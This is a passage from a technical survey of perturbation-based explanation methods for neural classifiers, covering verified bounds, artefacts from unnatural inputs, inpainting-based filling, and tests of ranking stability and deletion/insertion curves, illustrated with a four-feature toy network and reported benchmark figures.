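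These ranges can be far too wide, because the method treats every unit as independent of the others. Suppose each feature of the four-feature network may fall by up to 0.5. The sum a + b then lies between 1 and 2, and the ReLU term between 0 and 1. The method combines the lowest sum with the highest ReLU term, although the ReLU term is 0 when the sum is 1. This gives a lower bound of 0.15 on the output, but the true minimum is 0.85. The method can therefore prove the decision safe only up to a radius of 0.29 instead of 0.71.

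Wide ranges never lead to a false proof, though they may prevent the method from proving something true. They also make explanations larger. At a radius of 0.9, holding a fixed is enough to guarantee the decision, but this method can confirm that only if b is held fixed as well. More precise methods track how units depend on each other, which takes more computation.

### Scores from verified bounds

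EVA (explaining using verified perturbation analysis) turns such bounds into a score for each region of an image. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, in *Don't Lie to Me!*, start from the overlap, which is the highest score that any rival class could reach within the radius minus the lowest score that the predicted class could fall to. A flip is impossible if the overlap is below zero. The importance of a region is the amount by which the overlap shrinks when that region is held fixed:

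importance = overlap with everything free − overlap with the region held

The region's partners can still vary in the first term, so the score can detect backups. With exact bounds and a radius of 0.8, the scores for the four-feature network would be 0.42 each for a and b, 0.16 for c and 0.08 for d.

Fel and colleagues describe EVA as the first explainability method with a guarantee that it covers the entire set of perturbations. The guarantee applies to the overlap but not to the importance score, which is the difference between two cautious estimates and can be too high or too low. At a radius of 0.5, the true score of a is 0, because a and b can both fall by half without effect, but the simple range method gives it 0.35. This is an error in the bounds and doesn't reflect the network's behavior at that radius, though it happens to be a better guide to larger changes. Tighter bounds did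 help on handwritten digits, where the most precise combination of bounding methods scored better than the simple range method on all four of Fel and colleagues' quality measures.

They divided each image into a grid of 12 by 12 cells and compared the computation time with that of Greedy-AS, which can need more than 50,000 attacks for one explanation:

| Images | Explanations | EVA | Greedy-AS |
|---|---|---|---|
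| handwritten digits | 500 | 1.3 seconds | 335 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, small colour photographs | 500 | 12.7 seconds | 77 minutes |
| ImageNet | 100 | 1.8 hours | 50 hours |

For ImageNet, computing the bounds through all of VGG-16 was no longer practical, so Fel and colleagues tried random changes, recorded the range of each unit in the second-to-last layer, and applied verified bounds only from there to the output. This version loses the guarantee because random changes can miss a unit's highest or lowest value.

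### Freeing features one batch at a time

VeriX+ produces the verified explanation itself. The method, from Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, works as follows:

1. For each pixel, compute how low the score of the predicted class could fall if only that pixel changed within the radius. Put the pixels with the least effect first.
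2. Take the first half of the list and ask a solver whether any change to those pixels, together with those already free, could alter the class.
3. If the solver proves that none can, free the whole batch. If not, split the batch in half and try again, down to single pixels.
4. Treat the rest of the list in the same way. The pixels that could not be freed are the explanation.

An earlier version checked the pixels one at a time. Batching them saves many checks. Testing the most likely rival class first also saves many, because testing can stop at the first possible flip. The table shows the results for the convolutional networks, along with the earlier version's time.

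| Images | Radius | Pixels in the explanation | Time | Earlier time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 5% | 101 of 784 | 42 seconds | 439 seconds |
| traffic signs | 1% | 356 of 1,024 | 251 seconds | 1,898 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 554 of 1,024 | 371 seconds | 1,617 seconds |

These networks are tiny, with two convolutional layers of four channels each and one hidden layer of 20 units. Even so, guaranteeing the class of a CIFAR-10 photograph against changes of 1% to the other pixels requires holding more than half of its pixels fixed.

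A large explanation can therefore be a sign of a fragile network. Wu and colleagues trained another digit classifier on adversarial examples to make it more robust. The share of correctly classified digits that needed no pixels held fixed rose from 4% to 52%, and the average explanation for the rest shrank from 177 pixels to 128. Explanations were also more than twice as large for wrong predictions as for correct ones, so Wu and colleagues use a large explanation as a warning sign.

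Like a set from ReX, the explanation is minimal but may not be the smallest. The four-feature network shows how the ordering in step 1 can cause this. At a radius of 0.82, changing a or b alone does nothing, so both go to the front of the list. Freeing them together is safe as long as c and d stay fixed, because the output cannot fall below about 0.55. Neither c nor d can then be freed, so the explanation is c and d. Holding only a fixed would have given the same guarantee with half as many features. The proof is sound, but the explanation leaves out the two features that matter most, because step 1 orders features by changing them one at a time.

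Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation by shrinking the network. They merge units that behave alike and widen the ranges to cover the resulting error, so any explanation they prove for the small network also holds for the original. If the explanation is too large, they restore some units and continue from there, and the explanation shrinks as the network grows towards its original size.

### Smallest explanations for additive networks

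Finding the smallest verified explanation of an ordinary network can require a check of every combination of features, and each check is itself a hard problem. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, avoid this for networks with a special structure. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

output = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

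Because the features' contributions add up, the worst change to one feature does not depend on the others. The method bounds how far each feature could push the output towards the opposite decision within the radius, then sorts the features by that bound. It is always best to hold fixed the features with the largest bounds, so the method only has to find how many to hold. For 30 features, a binary search finds this number in about five checks of the full model, after the work on the single-feature networks.

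They compared the method with a procedure that frees one feature at a time, in order of sensitivity:

| Data | Features held, new method | Features held, one at a time | Time, new method | Time, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer | 4.0 | 16.3 | 36 seconds | 637 seconds |
| credit | 3.8 | 3.8 | 133 seconds | 408 seconds |
| FICO credit | 5.6 | 9.5 | 318 seconds | 250 seconds |

The new method always finds a set of the smallest possible size. It was slower on the FICO data but faster on the other two datasets.

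In the same experiments, Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced test values. The explanations then took 5 to 7 seconds to compute and were smaller, at about three features. But only 31% of them on the credit data and 25% on the FICO data guaranteed the decision, because the test values missed narrow dips in the single-feature networks' outputs.

In an additive model, no feature can mask another's effect on the output the way b masks a's in the four-feature network. For networks in which features can substitute for each other, computing a smallest verified explanation is still infeasible at the size of current models.

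## Keeping the search away from unnatural inputs

A search for a small change to the input that greatly damages the prediction can succeed without removing any evidence for that prediction. A network learns from ordinary inputs, and its output on unnatural ones can be almost arbitrary. The search may therefore find an unnatural input that causes damage as an artefact, rather than finding the feature that the prediction depends on.

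In the four-feature network, setting a to 0 does no damage, because b is still present. But if the search can go outside the allowed range of 0 to 1, it can set a to −1. The sum a + b is then 0, and the output falls from 1.0 to 0.3, the same drop as removing both a and b. An analyst who saw only the score would conclude that the prediction needs a, when b can replace it.

A search has far more room for such tricks in a photograph, because small changes to many values can add up. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Suppose a linear classifier gives each one a weight of 0.001 or −0.001. Changing every value by 0.01 in the harmful direction lowers the output by 1.5, whereas changes of the same size in random directions typically move it by about 0.004. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) gives this accumulation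 as one explanation for adversarial examples. Another is that a small change can grow from layer to layer in a deep network.

Fong and Vedaldi show two masks that went wrong in this way. In a photograph of a cup, the search drew elaborate swirls along the rim. In a photograph with a pole, it left the pole unchanged and put sharp shapes in the sky. Both altered images fooled the classifier, but neither mask shows what the classifier had recognised. The pole search penalised the mask's size and roughness with the same weights as their main method, but replaced pixels with a constant colour instead of blurring them. The penalties were therefore not enough by themselves.

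Artefacts also occur without a search. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, describe an image of a freight car that a classifier recognised with probability 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered the probability to 0.391. Greying out pieces of the background, with the car still visible, lowered it to 0.003.

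### Coarse masks, smoothness and jitter

Fong and Vedaldi's main method has three precautions against such patterns. The first is its coarse mask. The algorithm enlarges the 28 by 28 cells eightfold and smooths them, so each value controls roughly 64 pixels and the mask cannot trace fine swirls. The second is the roughness penalty, a form of total variation:

roughness = sum over all cells of (|difference from the cell to the right|³ + |difference from the cell below|³)

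A jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring cells adds 1 to this sum. Spreading the same rise over four steps of 0.25 adds only 4 × 0.25³ ≈ 0.06. Without the cube, both would add 1, so the cube favours gradual edges. The third precaution is jitter, the random shifts of up to three pixels, which penalise any pattern that works only in one exact position.

These precautions also remove real detail. Chang and colleagues found that a stronger total-variation penalty reduced artefacts further but could erase genuine signal. The right strength for these precautions depends on the replacement value, since filling with the average colour needed coarser masks than filling with generated content. It also depends on the weight on mask size in the objective. When that weight was low, every method they compared was prone to artefacts. Blurring produced small stray patches, and random colours produced lines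 away from the object.

Fong and colleagues build smoothness into their extremal masks. Ordinary smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, which lowers the peaks. They use max-convolution instead:

smooth mask at u = largest value, over all positions v, of k(u − v) × original mask at v

Here k is a blob that equals 1 at its centre and fades outwards. Suppose a row of mask values is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and the blob has the values 0.5, 1, 0.5. Ordinary smoothing gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, so the mask no longer keeps any pixel fully. Max-convolution gives 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0. Fong and colleagues prove that max-convolution always keeps a value of 1 at 1, and that the smoothed mask is never steeper than the blob. In practice they use a soft approximation to the maximum, because an exact maximum passes the gradient back to only one position at a time.

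### Completeness and soundness

Smooth masks look better to people, but that alone does not make them better explanations. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) looked for a reason to prefer them that does not depend on appearance. They treat a mask as a proof that the network assigns a particular label to the input. A good method should be able to produce such proofs for the labels the network does assign (completeness) but not for other labels (soundness).

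To test this, they make a separate map for every label. They keep the highest-scoring pixels, grey out the rest and record the label's probability, then average over every possible number of kept pixels. Apart from small floors that limit the influence of negligible probabilities, the scores are:

completeness = average probability with top pixels kept / original probability

soundness = original probability / average probability with top pixels kept

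Completeness and soundness are both capped at 1, and each image gets the score of its worst label. For one photograph, the network assigned a probability of 0.67 to "desk" and 0.13 to "desktop computer". Reducing the smoothness penalty to a tenth of its value raised the average for "desk" from 0.65 to 0.70, which slightly improved completeness. But it also raised the average for "desktop computer" from 0.15 to 0.29, more than twice the label's probability for the whole image, so soundness fell from 0.89 to 0.44.

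The same thing happened across 1,000 images from a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Mask | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| 56 by 56, full smoothness penalty | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 56 by 56, a tenth of the penalty | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 224 by 224, full smoothness penalty | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| random scores | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Coarseness and smoothness each lowered completeness by two or three points and raised soundness by about 20 points or more. However, soundness means little by itself, because random scores had higher soundness than two of the optimised masks.

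Gupta and colleagues explain the gain with a linear classifier. Suppose six features contribute 3, −1, 3, −1, 3 and −1, so the total is 6 and the label is positive. A mask that can keep any features could keep only the three negative ones, which total −3 and support the negative label. A mask that must keep an unbroken run of at least two features always gets a positive total. Gupta and colleagues also prove that, when features are in random order, a long enough run is very likely to reflect the overall total, so a mask cannot pick out only the evidence for the wrong label.

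A smoothness penalty does not eliminate false proofs. For one small photograph, the network gave "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" at most 0.00001. Even with the penalty, a mask for "frog" reached an average "frog" probability of about 0.71.

### Masking edges and textures

A smooth mask cannot separate overlapping things, such as a harp and the child playing it in a photograph. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, address this with ShearletX, which rewrites the image as a sum of shearlets, small wave patterns of different sizes, positions and directions. The mask keeps or removes each pattern, and the method converts the masked sum back into pixels. ShearletX searches for a mask that preserves the class probability while keeping few patterns and little brightness in the final image. In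 the harp photograph, the final image keeps the harp and drops the child.

The mask needs no smoothness penalty, because it can only weaken patterns that the image already contains. Kolek and colleagues prove that, for an idealised image with unlimited resolution, this cannot create a new edge. For real images, they measure false edges with a hallucination score:

hallucination score = edge pixels in the explanation but not in the image / edge pixels in the image

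The comparison used 500 ImageNet photographs. Pixel masks without a smoothness constraint had extremely high hallucination scores, and one produced a barn that was not in the photograph. Smooth pixel masks scored close to zero, and ShearletX scored moderately higher. ShearletX also kept less information for the same share of the original probability, but it takes about five times as long as a smooth pixel mask. The hallucination score counts only edges, so it could miss artefacts made of colour or faint texture.

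### Penalising changes inside the network

Elliott and colleagues leave the mask out and constrain the network's response. They search for an altered image that minimises this sum:

(margin − target)² + 10,000 × change in internal features + change in pixels

The margin is the score of the current class minus the highest score among the other classes, so a negative margin means the decision has flipped. The target margin is −2, and both changes are measured by their squared L2 norm. An adversarial change is tiny in pixels but grows as it passes through the layers, so the middle term penalizes it heavily. The remaining changes tend to concentrate on the object.

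On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the penalty reduced localisation error from 46% to 43%. The layers to penalise were chosen using the first 1,000 validation photographs, which probably overlap with the test set. Localisation error measures agreement with a box around the object, which is only indirect evidence about artefacts. The method needs access to the network's layers, and it brings back the problem of choosing a weight. Removing real evidence also changes the internal features, so a heavy penalty can suppress genuine effects along with artefacts.

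### Blur and generated content

Fong and Vedaldi prefer blur to a constant colour or noise because it creates fewer sharp contrasts. The drawback is that blur leaves evidence behind. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs at the usual strength of 10 pixels, and the classifier's average confidence in the original class was still 0.32. They also cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs and filled the hole in four ways:

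| Filling | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| none (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| blur | 26.4% |
| grey | 13.3% |
| generated background | 8.9% |
| noise | 4.4% |

The outline of a grey-filled hole still shows the shape of a bird, which may explain part of the 13.3%. Noise gave the lowest figure but is not necessarily the best filling, because the test does not show whether the network lost the evidence or was disrupted by the noise.

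Generated filling uses a second network, trained to complete pictures, to paint something plausible into the gap. Chang and colleagues built a search around this idea, called FIDO:

1. Give every pixel a 50% probability of removal.
2. Draw several masks of zeros and ones from these probabilities.
3. Let the generator fill in the removed pixels to match the rest.
4. Measure the log-odds of the class, adjust the probabilities and repeat 300 times.

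The final probabilities are the importance scores. The masks contain only zeros and ones because a generator needs each pixel marked as either missing or present. When Chang and colleagues used the same generator in a search that allowed mask values between zero and one, they had to choose a cut-off, and localisation error ranged from 57.5% to 90.2% depending on the cut-off.

They tested six fillings on 50,000 photographs with a preservation search. The crop score, proposed by Dabkowski and Gal, rewards a small crop that the classifier still recognises. Lower values are better in both columns.

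| Filling | Crop score | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| average colour | 0.84 | 53.1% |
| blur | 0.77 | 51.6% |
| random colour | 0.73 | 50.8% |
| average of nearby kept pixels | 0.54 | 46.7% |
| simpler generator | 0.43 | 50.2% |
| stronger generator | −0.02 | 57.0% |

The stronger generator led to the most compact evidence but the worst match with the boxes people drew. Chang and colleagues also estimated artefacts by measuring how much of each map lay outside the boxes, and the stronger generator did best on this measure. This estimate can count real evidence as an artefact. In one photograph of a fish, for example, their map marked part of the surrounding net, which apparently helped the classifier.

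Agarwal and Nguyen used a generator to fill in the removed regions in three existing methods. Moving a 53-pixel sliding patch over areas outside the object changed the probability by 0.09 on average when the patch was grey and by 0.04 when it held generated content. Localisation error fell from 41.9% to 39.0% for the sliding patch and from 28.1% to 26.6% for LIME. Their best method, based on Fong and Vedaldi's deletion search, had an error of 24.0%, compared with 29.4% for the original search. Most of that gain came from simplifying the search, which reduced the error to 24.4% with ordinary blur.

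Generators have improved since then. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, used the internal features of a classifier to measure how far LIME's altered images were from real photographs. The distance was 30.5 when segments were filled with their own average colour, 56.5 with Agarwal and Nguyen's generator and 6.7 with a newer generator called LaMa. By this measure, the older generator's images were less natural than those filled with plain colour. An explanation took about 12 seconds with LaMa and 4 seconds with plain colour. Diffusion models can produce still better pictures but take much more computation. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) uses one on drone images.

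Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the classifier's output instead of using a generator. Their example is a classifier that detects a brain tumour in a scan but labels the scan healthy when irrelevant patches are blacked out and the tumour is still visible. They fit a linear formula that turns the raw scores for altered scans into scores that match the predictions for the intact ones. Because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, they recommend fitting a separate formula for each share removed. The method takes little computation and needs only the classifier's outputs. However, the formula is fitted to restore the original prediction even when an alteration has removed real evidence, so it may hide some of the real effect of losing that evidence.

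### When the filling restores the object

A good generator can also undermine the removal by adding features of the remaining object to the region it fills. Agarwal and Nguyen took 50 photographs of birds, kept only the bird and had the generator fill in the background. It painted feathers and beaks there. Removing the bird and filling the hole from the background worked well. They therefore recommend generated filling for deletion rather than preservation, whereas Chang and colleagues chose preservation because their deletion maps had more artefacts. Deletion and preservation have different weaknesses, so a result that holds under both is more convincing.

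Lindl and colleagues found that a stronger generator can restore an object from small traces of it. When they masked three rose hips in a photograph, thin traces remained at the borders, and LaMa used these to paint the rose hips back. Expanding the mask by a few pixels fixed this. On 100 photographs, expanding the mask by 3 pixels gave the best average crop score, and expanding it by 8 pixels gave a worse score than not expanding it.

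Such an expansion increases the size of the perturbation. Adding 3 pixels on every side of a 32-pixel square increases its area by 41%, and adding 8 pixels more than doubles it. An analyst comparing damage at equal size should use the expanded area.

Repainting very large or scattered regions causes other problems. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a diffusion model to repaint images towards their second most likely class. It repaints at most 50% of the image, because beyond that the diffusion model often just adds another object. It also repaints in patches of 16 pixels, because the model handles isolated pixels badly.

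Even a perfect generator can hide a feature that the network uses. Suppose that c always equals a in the data behind the four-feature network. Because a is 1, the generator will fill in c with 1. The damage is then 0, although c contributes 0.2 to the network's output. Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, call such cases false negatives, and describe artefacts from cruder fillings as false positives. They propose filling with knockoffs, which follow the same statistical pattern as the data but resemble the original values as little as possible. They tested this only on handwritten digits, where the quality of the knockoffs depended heavily on the generator's settings. Kolek and colleagues fill with noise because a mask may leave out relevant parts if a generator can restore them.

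### Whether artefacts should count

Artefacts are still real model behaviour. The classifier did fail on the altered cup, and setting a to −1 does lower the output to 0.3. Excluding such cases changes the question from what can change the output to what changes it on ordinary inputs.

Fong and Vedaldi want the second question answered. They accept that artefacts reveal something about a network, but they are interested in how it behaves under normal operating conditions, where such inputs almost never occur. Chang and colleagues go further and call any explanation that relies on unfamiliar inputs unsatisfactory, because the classifier's behaviour on them is ill-defined. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) objects that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but a score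 based on unfamiliar inputs partly reflects other things. Sridhar and colleagues' scan shows the practical harm, since a doctor might conclude that the black patches had covered signs of a tumour.

One argument for keeping artefacts is that "unnatural" is a human judgement. Gupta and colleagues point out that what looks like an artefact to a person may matter to the network's decision. If a classifier relies on a fine texture that people cannot see, a smooth mask will hide that reliance. Using a generator also makes the scores depend on a second network, which may have its own gaps. Unnatural inputs also occur in practice, because cameras get dirty, sensors fail, and some people alter inputs on purpose.

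Whether to restrict the search to natural inputs should depend on what the explanation is for. Someone checking whether a medical classifier relies on the tumour needs ordinary inputs, while someone defending a system against attack needs to know everything that can change the output. If a is a sensor reading and the sensor returns −1 when it fails, the model can receive that value in use, so the drop to 0.3 is a finding rather than an artefact. The line between natural and unnatural inputs is not always clear. For example, a dog with its face hidden behind a ball is rare but natural.

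### Signs of an artefact

The easiest sign of an unnatural input to spot is a mask that is scattered or follows thin lines away from any object. This sign is not conclusive, because real evidence can also be scattered, as when a photograph contains several seals. Shifting the mask by two or three pixels is a quick check. A mask that covers a seal's face should still lower the seal score after a small shift, but a pattern that relies on exact alignment often loses its effect.

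Comparing replacement values can help show whether a drop in the network's score comes from the replacement itself. The analyst can keep the mask fixed and fill the gap with blur, then the average colour, then generated content. If the score drops with only one colour, that colour probably caused the drop. If the drop disappears only with generated content, the generator may have painted the object back, so the analyst should check the filled image.

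It also helps to record which class the altered inputs receive. In *Explaining an image classifier's decisions using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME on 200 photographs, and the classifier assigned 20.5% of the versions with greyed-out parts to three classes, "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and a kind of mushroom. When a generative model filled in those parts instead, the classes were spread almost evenly. The 20.5% may not be typical, because they had picked photographs on which one filling gave much more stable maps than the other. But if the classifier labels unrelated photographs "jigsaw puzzle" once parts of them are grey, the grey shapes are clearly affecting its output.

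Masks or scores that shift with the random seed are a weaker sign of unnatural inputs. Agarwal and Nguyen repeated LIME with five sets of 500 random samples. With 150 segments, the average rank correlation between the resulting maps was 0.16 for grey filling and 0.38 for generated filling. Lindl and colleagues found the opposite when they filled each segment with its own average colour. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between ten runs was 0.89 for plain colour, 0.85 for LaMa and 0.72 for the older generator. They suggest that generated content varies more because it depends on which other segments are missing.

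Backups can also make the mask change from one seed to another. A preservation search on the four-feature network may return feature a with one seed and feature b with another, and both answers are correct. To tell this apart from an artefact, the analyst can test each mask with several replacement values, then remove a and b together. If they are backups, each will preserve the decision alone, and removing both will flip it.

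## Testing whether the scores depend on the chosen size

A ranking of features may hold only at the size the analyst happened to choose. The test for this has four steps:

1. Repeat the analysis over a range of sizes, with at least two replacement values and several random seeds.
2. Measure how closely the resulting rankings agree.
3. Compare the damage from removing the top-ranked features with the damage from random masks of the same size.
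4. Replace the network's weights with random numbers and check that the scores change.

The tested sizes should range from changes that do almost nothing to changes that destroy the prediction. A narrow range can give false reassurance. In the four-feature network, for example, c ranks above the pair a and b at every reduction below about 58%. The replacement value should be varied separately, because perturbing the pair does no damage at all when that value is 0.5.

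Runs that differ only in their seed show how much disagreement comes from random sampling. If the scores from two sizes agree as closely as the scores from two seeds, the sweep provides no evidence that size matters. Sarpong and Commey recommend a similar order of checks when two methods disagree. The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their replacement values, then measures the sampling error of each against a run with more samples. They treat the disagreement as substantive only if it remains after these checks.

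### Comparing two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings. It is 1 when they are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For n features without ties:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Tied features share the average of their ranks, and the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks then replaces the formula. Top-k overlap looks only at the top of the list:

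top-k overlap = number of features in the top k of both rankings / k

The table shows both measures for RISE, which keeps a random share of the features in each run. It compares each ranking of the four features with the ranking at a share of 0.5.

| Share kept | Ranking | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | a and b tied, c, d | 1 | 100% |
| 0.8 | c, a and b tied, d | 0.33 | 50% |
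| 0.9 | c, d, a and b tied | −0.78 | 0% |

Rank correlation and top-k overlap can disagree on larger inputs. Suppose only ten of 100 patches matter, and two runs rank those ten first in the same order but put the other 90 in random order. The top-10 overlap is 100%, but the rank correlation averages only 0.27, because most of the ranking is noise. Top-k overlap has a different weakness, since unrelated rankings still overlap by k/n on average, or 10% here. Reporting both avoids most misunderstandings.

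The best baseline for judging either measure is the agreement between runs with different random seeds. For a rough comparison, Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six explanation methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Random masks of equal size

A stable ranking can still be wrong. Removing one feature at a time ranks c and d above a and b under any seed, but comparing pairs reveals the error. Removing c and d together does 0.3 damage, only slightly more than the average of 0.27 over all six pairs, while removing a and b together does 0.7.

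In photographs, a random mask should match the real one in shape as well as area. Scattered pixels create fine patterns that can ruin a prediction wherever they lie, so they make a poor control for a compact patch. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) solves this by using controls taken from maps that the same method produced for other images. These maps have similar textures and values but no connection to the image being tested. The procedure removes pixels until the predicted class changes and records how much of the image's signal has been removed by then. It then compares the result for the image's own map with the result for the maps from other images.

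A catalogue of evaluation tests from DFKI, a German AI research centre, also lists simple edge detectors as a control. If a method does no better than an edge detector, we learn little about the network from it.

### Randomising the weights

Importance scores should depend on what the network has learned. Sarpong and Commey describe two checks that Adebayo and colleagues proposed. The first replaces the network's weights with random values, one layer at a time or cumulatively, and the second retrains the network on shuffled labels. Both should change the scores substantially. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two methods that send a modified gradient back through the network, failed the first check.

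Perturbation methods use the network's output, so they should usually pass, but the result can depend on the perturbation size. In the four-feature network, removing a alone fails because it does no damage, whatever number replaces the weight of 0.7. Removing a and b together passes because the damage equals that weight. A mask search could also fail if its smoothness penalty or starting mask largely determines the result.

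Passing is necessary but not sufficient, as Sarpong and Commey stress. Scores can change with the weights and still rank the features badly.

### Radar images of floods

*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) varies both the patch and its replacement for a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. The dataset has about 450 hand-labelled images, each 512 by 512 pixels, from 11 floods. A patch's score is the average fall in the probability of water across the area the network had marked as water, excluding the patch itself.

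Schlegel and Hänsch used square patches 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide, with and without overlap, and irregular segments of matching size that follow the outlines in the image. Larger patches had higher scores, as expected, since a single 128-pixel patch covers a sixteenth of the image. Larger patches also combined a narrow river and its banks into one score, so readers could not tell which had mattered. Small patches separated the two but had weaker effects and took far more computation, since covering the image without overlap takes 4,096 runs with the smallest patches and 16 with the largest. Schlegel and Hänsch judged the effect of patch size by eye and did not measure how much the rankings changed.

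The replacement value made a clearer difference:

| Replacement | Regions that ranked highest |
|---|---|
| lowest value in the image | dry land |
| average value of dry land | water or dry land, depending on the scene |
| random value drawn from the surroundings | much the same as the average |
| patch from another image | much the same as the average |
| the same pixels, shuffled | boundaries between water and land |

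Water looks dark on radar, so the lowest value resembles water and harms predictions most on land. The three middle replacements give similar results because most of the dataset is dry land, so random draws usually look like land too. With the average value, water supported the prediction in two of five groups of images and counted against it in the other three. Part of that difference arises because Schlegel and Hänsch formed the groups partly from the scores.

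Pihlgren and Främling (2025) varied more of the procedure in their study of segmentation and smoothing. According to Schlegel and Hänsch, they started from RISE and compared grids with irregular segments, several ways of sampling the masks, different numbers of samples and several formulas for turning outputs into scores. They replaced removed segments with a constant value that faded towards each segment's edge. They judged the maps by removing the most important regions first and, separately, the least important first. The choice of segments and samples appeared to affect the explanations more than the formula did. These are largely choices about size, since they determine how large each piece is and how many pieces are removed together.

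### Deletion and insertion curves

Agreement between rankings does not show which ranking is better. The most common test for that is the deletion curve, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with RISE:

1. Rank the features by importance score.
2. Remove the highest-ranked feature, or a batch of them, and record the output.
3. Remove the next one as well, and continue until nothing is left.
4. Plot the output against the share removed and compute the area under the curve.

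A low area is better because the output should drop sharply early on. For the ranking a, b, c, d, the four-feature network's outputs are 1.0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Each output is the height of a bar with width 1/4, so the area is (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0) / 4 = 0.35.

The insertion curve starts with everything removed and restores the highest-ranked features first, so a larger area under the curve is better. It passes through the same inputs, in reverse order, as a deletion curve that removes the lowest-ranked features first. The table shows four rankings, each scored in four ways.

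| Ranking | Deletion, one at a time | Deletion, two at a time | Deletion, replacement value 0.5 | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| c, a, b, d | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| c, d, a, b | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| a, c, d, b | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The curve covers every size, but it still requires a step size and a replacement value, and both choices can change which ranking scores best. The ranking c, a, b, d scores better than c, d, a, b when features are removed one at a time but worse when they are removed in pairs. With a replacement value of 0.5, the best ranking puts a and b last. Under insertion, the best ranking is a, c, d, b, which puts the backup feature last. Testing a ranking with the same replacement value that produced it may therefore only confirm the original choice.

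Schlegel and Hänsch met this problem with flood images. They first deleted regions by adding noise, but the network classified every deleted region as water. They then replaced water with the average value of land, and land with the average value of water. Maps that ranked water first did best on this test. The test probably favours such maps because painting land over water removes water from the same place where the test measures it, whereas the importance scores excluded the covered patch. Shuffled pixels gave a low area of about 0.3 in three groups of images, but Schlegel and Hänsch warn that this may be a coincidence. Shuffling breaks up small patches of water, so these patches rank highly even if the network is mainly responding to the broken boundaries.

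### Different results for different classes

A deletion test can also work for one class and fail for another. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested five explanation methods on two networks and four datasets of recordings. They replaced time points in steps of 2%, up to half of each recording, using six replacement rules and a range of constants. They measured the average gap between two curves, one for replacing the least important points first and one for replacing the most important first. A gap near zero means the ranking made no difference.

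They then subtracted half the difference between the two classes' averages. When both classes have equally many recordings, the result is simply the lower of the two averages, which makes it possible to work out the higher one too. These are the approximate figures for one network, ResNet, when the explanation method hides time points and the test replaces them with zero:

| Dataset | Average gap | Class with the lower gap | Class with the higher gap |
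|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.255 |
| FordB | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.106 |
| Wafer | 0.138 | 0.013 | 0.263 |

Nearly all of the apparent success comes from one class. Baer and colleagues suggest that the networks have learned to associate certain values, such as zero, with a particular class. Filling in zeros would then support that class regardless of what information it removes. The drop was much smaller on the fourth dataset, which has seven classes, from 0.271 to 0.226, but averaging over many pairs of classes may hide differences between some of them.

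The replacement rules with the best averages often had the largest gaps between classes, so choosing a rule by its average can widen the gap. A sweep over sizes should therefore include separate results for each predicted class. Otherwise, a ranking may look stable only because the model's output barely changes for half of the inputs at any size.

### Methods trained on the test

A method that optimises deletion and insertion has an advantage when it is evaluated on the same curves. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger et al., 2026) trains a network called AHA to produce importance maps by minimising the area under the deletion curve minus the area under the insertion curve. Sorting has no useful gradient, so the paper replaces the strict ranking with a soft one in which each region belongs partly to several ranks. It ranks regions instead of single pixels during training because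 a pixel-level search could exploit fine patterns that fool the classifier.

Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that deletion and insertion are only proxies for a good explanation, and that both are sensitive to the replacement image and to how pixels are removed. They added other tests to show that their gains were not artefacts of the training objective. The table compares AHA with TIS, which removes sets of patches, and MDA, which searches for the best patch order for each image using the same kind of curves. Higher values are better throughout.

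| Method | Insertion minus deletion, three replacements | Insertion minus deletion, MDA's settings | ROAD | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.473 | 0.716 | 0.555 | 0.471 |
| TIS | 0.496 | 0.565 | 0.543 | 0.230 |
| MDA | 0.456 | 0.624 | 0.498 | 0.497 |

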